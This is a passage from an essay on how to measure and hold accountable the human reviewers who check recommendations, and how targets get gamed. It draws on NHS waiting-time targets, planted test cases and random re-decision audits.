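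Both plans pay £50 on average, so the coin toss encourages balance only if the reviewer dislikes risk. A reviewer who doesn't mind risk will spend all ten hours on whichever type is more pleasant. Someone who strongly prefers loans may also accept the gamble. Ederer, Holden and Meyer find that vagueness is more likely to be worthwhile when workers are quite averse to risk and only slightly prefer one task to the other. It also helps if the employer badly needs both tasks done, and if the measures are fairly accurate or tend to err in the same direction.

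The drawback of vague rules is that they make the worker's pay less predictable for a given amount of effort, and people who dislike risk usually want compensation for that. Vague rules also can't direct effort towards work that none of the possible measures captures. If the employer chooses at random between override rate and review time, a reviewer can satisfy both by making a few arbitrary overrides and leaving some files open. The model therefore supports keeping reviewers unsure which cases a manager will examine closely more than it supports keeping them unsure which poor measure will count.

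### Four proposals and how people could game them

The simplest proposal is to use a number only to start an inquiry, as Minnesota's draft policy does with a high override rate. Manheim compares such measures to engine noise in a car, which rarely identifies the fault but is a good reason to look for one. Reviewers can game the trigger by staying just short of it, and a manager who dislikes inquiries can accept the same stock explanation every time. An office can weaken both incentives by also opening inquiries into a few randomly chosen reviewers whose numbers look normal. It would then also learn whether the reviewers flagged by the trigger do worse work than those chosen at random.

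A number meant for inquiries can still turn into a target over time. Manheim describes a British reading test that researchers developed to find young children at risk of falling behind, and that officials then used to judge teachers and schools. An office could guard against this by keeping the number out of appraisals and counting only the findings of an inquiry.

Another proposal is to apply the target to the institution instead of the individual reviewer. This protects reviewers who had an unusual run of cases, and puts pressure on the people who control caseloads and training. But the English targets applied to institutions, and the hospitals passed the pressure on to their staff. Gruber and colleagues quote a medical student who said that managers began to appear when a patient's stay approached three and a half hours. Institutions can also game a target in ways that a reviewer can't,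 such as changing definitions or moving staff to whatever the regulator is measuring. A bad department can also go unnoticed in an institution's average. Bevan and Hood cite a study that found no relationship between hospitals' star ratings and the quality of their critical care.

A regulator could instead have outsiders draw the sample of cases and define what counts as an error. In 2002, outside auditors made spot checks at 41 NHS organisations in England and found reporting errors at 19 and evidence of deliberate misreporting at 3. An earlier investigation looked at nine organisations that had improperly adjusted their waiting lists, and five of those cases had been revealed only after outsiders applied pressure.

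Outsiders have incentives too. Bevan and Hood suspect that the government may have avoided looking for gaming because it wanted to report shorter waits. An auditor chosen and paid by the organisation it audits may prefer a lenient definition of error. Outsiders should therefore answer to someone who doesn't benefit from a good result. They should also copy the files as soon as they choose them, because advance notice of the sample would let staff tidy up the files, as KPMG's auditors did. Bevan and Hood favour visits in person, partly because staff often tell inspectors things that don't appear in the data.

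Outsiders can also plant test cases, such as invented job applications with a wrong recommendation. Airport security software similarly adds images of fictional weapons to X-rays of real bags. Planted cases with wrong recommendations can directly measure *c*, the share of wrong recommendations the reviewer catches, which the override rate can't. Planted cases with correct recommendations measure *f*, the share the reviewer wrongly changes.

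But reviewers may learn to recognise the planted cases. The invented applicants might have no online history, or their files might all arrive on a Monday. Suppose a reviewer catches half of the real errors but recognises 30 of 50 planted ones. The reviewer will catch all 30 of those and about 10 of the other 20, and score 80 percent. This is a prediction, which the office could test by comparing the score with the catch rate on real errors that later come to light. Planted cases would be harder to spot if the office used old cases whose correct answer is now known and changed the identifying details. The office must also make sure that an invented applicant doesn't take a real one's place.

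The last proposal is to score decisions against independent outcomes, such as appeal rulings. This comes closest to measuring what matters, but reviewers and managers can influence which decisions get tested. They could discourage appeals, settle the ones they expect to lose before a ruling, or avoid difficult cases. Bevan and Hood report anecdotal evidence that surgeons became reluctant to operate on high-risk patients once their death rates were public. With a death rate of about 2 percent, a surgeon who does 100 operations expects two deaths, and one more death raises the rate by half.

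An organisation can prevent some gaming by having an independent panel decide a random sample of cases again, whether or not anyone appealed. The sample would include people who were wrongly refused but never complained, and people who wrongly benefited and had no reason to complain. Reviewers couldn't keep a case out of the sample by making it hard to appeal. This would cost more than waiting for appeals, and the panel could make mistakes too.

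### Holding reviewers to account without targets

Managers may object that they can't hold reviewers to account without targets, and the Scottish comparison gives this objection some support. Scotland promised patients a maximum wait but imposed no strong penalties for exceeding it, and its waits got longer while England's fell. This suggests that good intentions and a general promise may not be enough to change how people work.

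A manager can attach consequences to the quality of a reviewer's decisions instead of a number from a log. Suppose an office has 40 reviewers, and each year an independent checker takes 50 random cases from each reviewer and decides them again from scratch. At 15 minutes a case, this takes 500 hours a year, or about a third of one full-time job. A reviewer who gets 4 percent of cases wrong will average 2 errors in the sample, while one who gets 12 percent wrong will average 6.

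If the office looks more closely at anyone with 6 or more errors, each year it will pick out slightly more than half of the reviewers with a 12 percent error rate and fewer than 2 percent of those with a 4 percent rate. The closer look should cover more cases and let the reviewer explain them. If it confirms the problem, the manager can provide training, reduce the caseload or eventually move the person to other work. People could game the error count too, for example by persuading a friendly checker to overlook some errors. But a reviewer who doesn't know which cases will be checked has few ways to reduce the count other than deciding cases correctly.

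Human judgement also has problems as a basis for accountability. Manheim warns that people may flatter their evaluators or turn on one another when rewards are limited, and radiologists' lenient scores for colleagues show that checkers can go easy on their peers out of courtesy. So the checker shouldn't be a colleague whose work the reviewer will later check, and any peer learning should stay separate from these checks.

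Targets can also weaken accountability. When someone asks about a bad decision, a reviewer who has met an override target can point to the number, and so can the manager. Checking a random sample of decisions instead requires both to explain why particular applicants were turned down.
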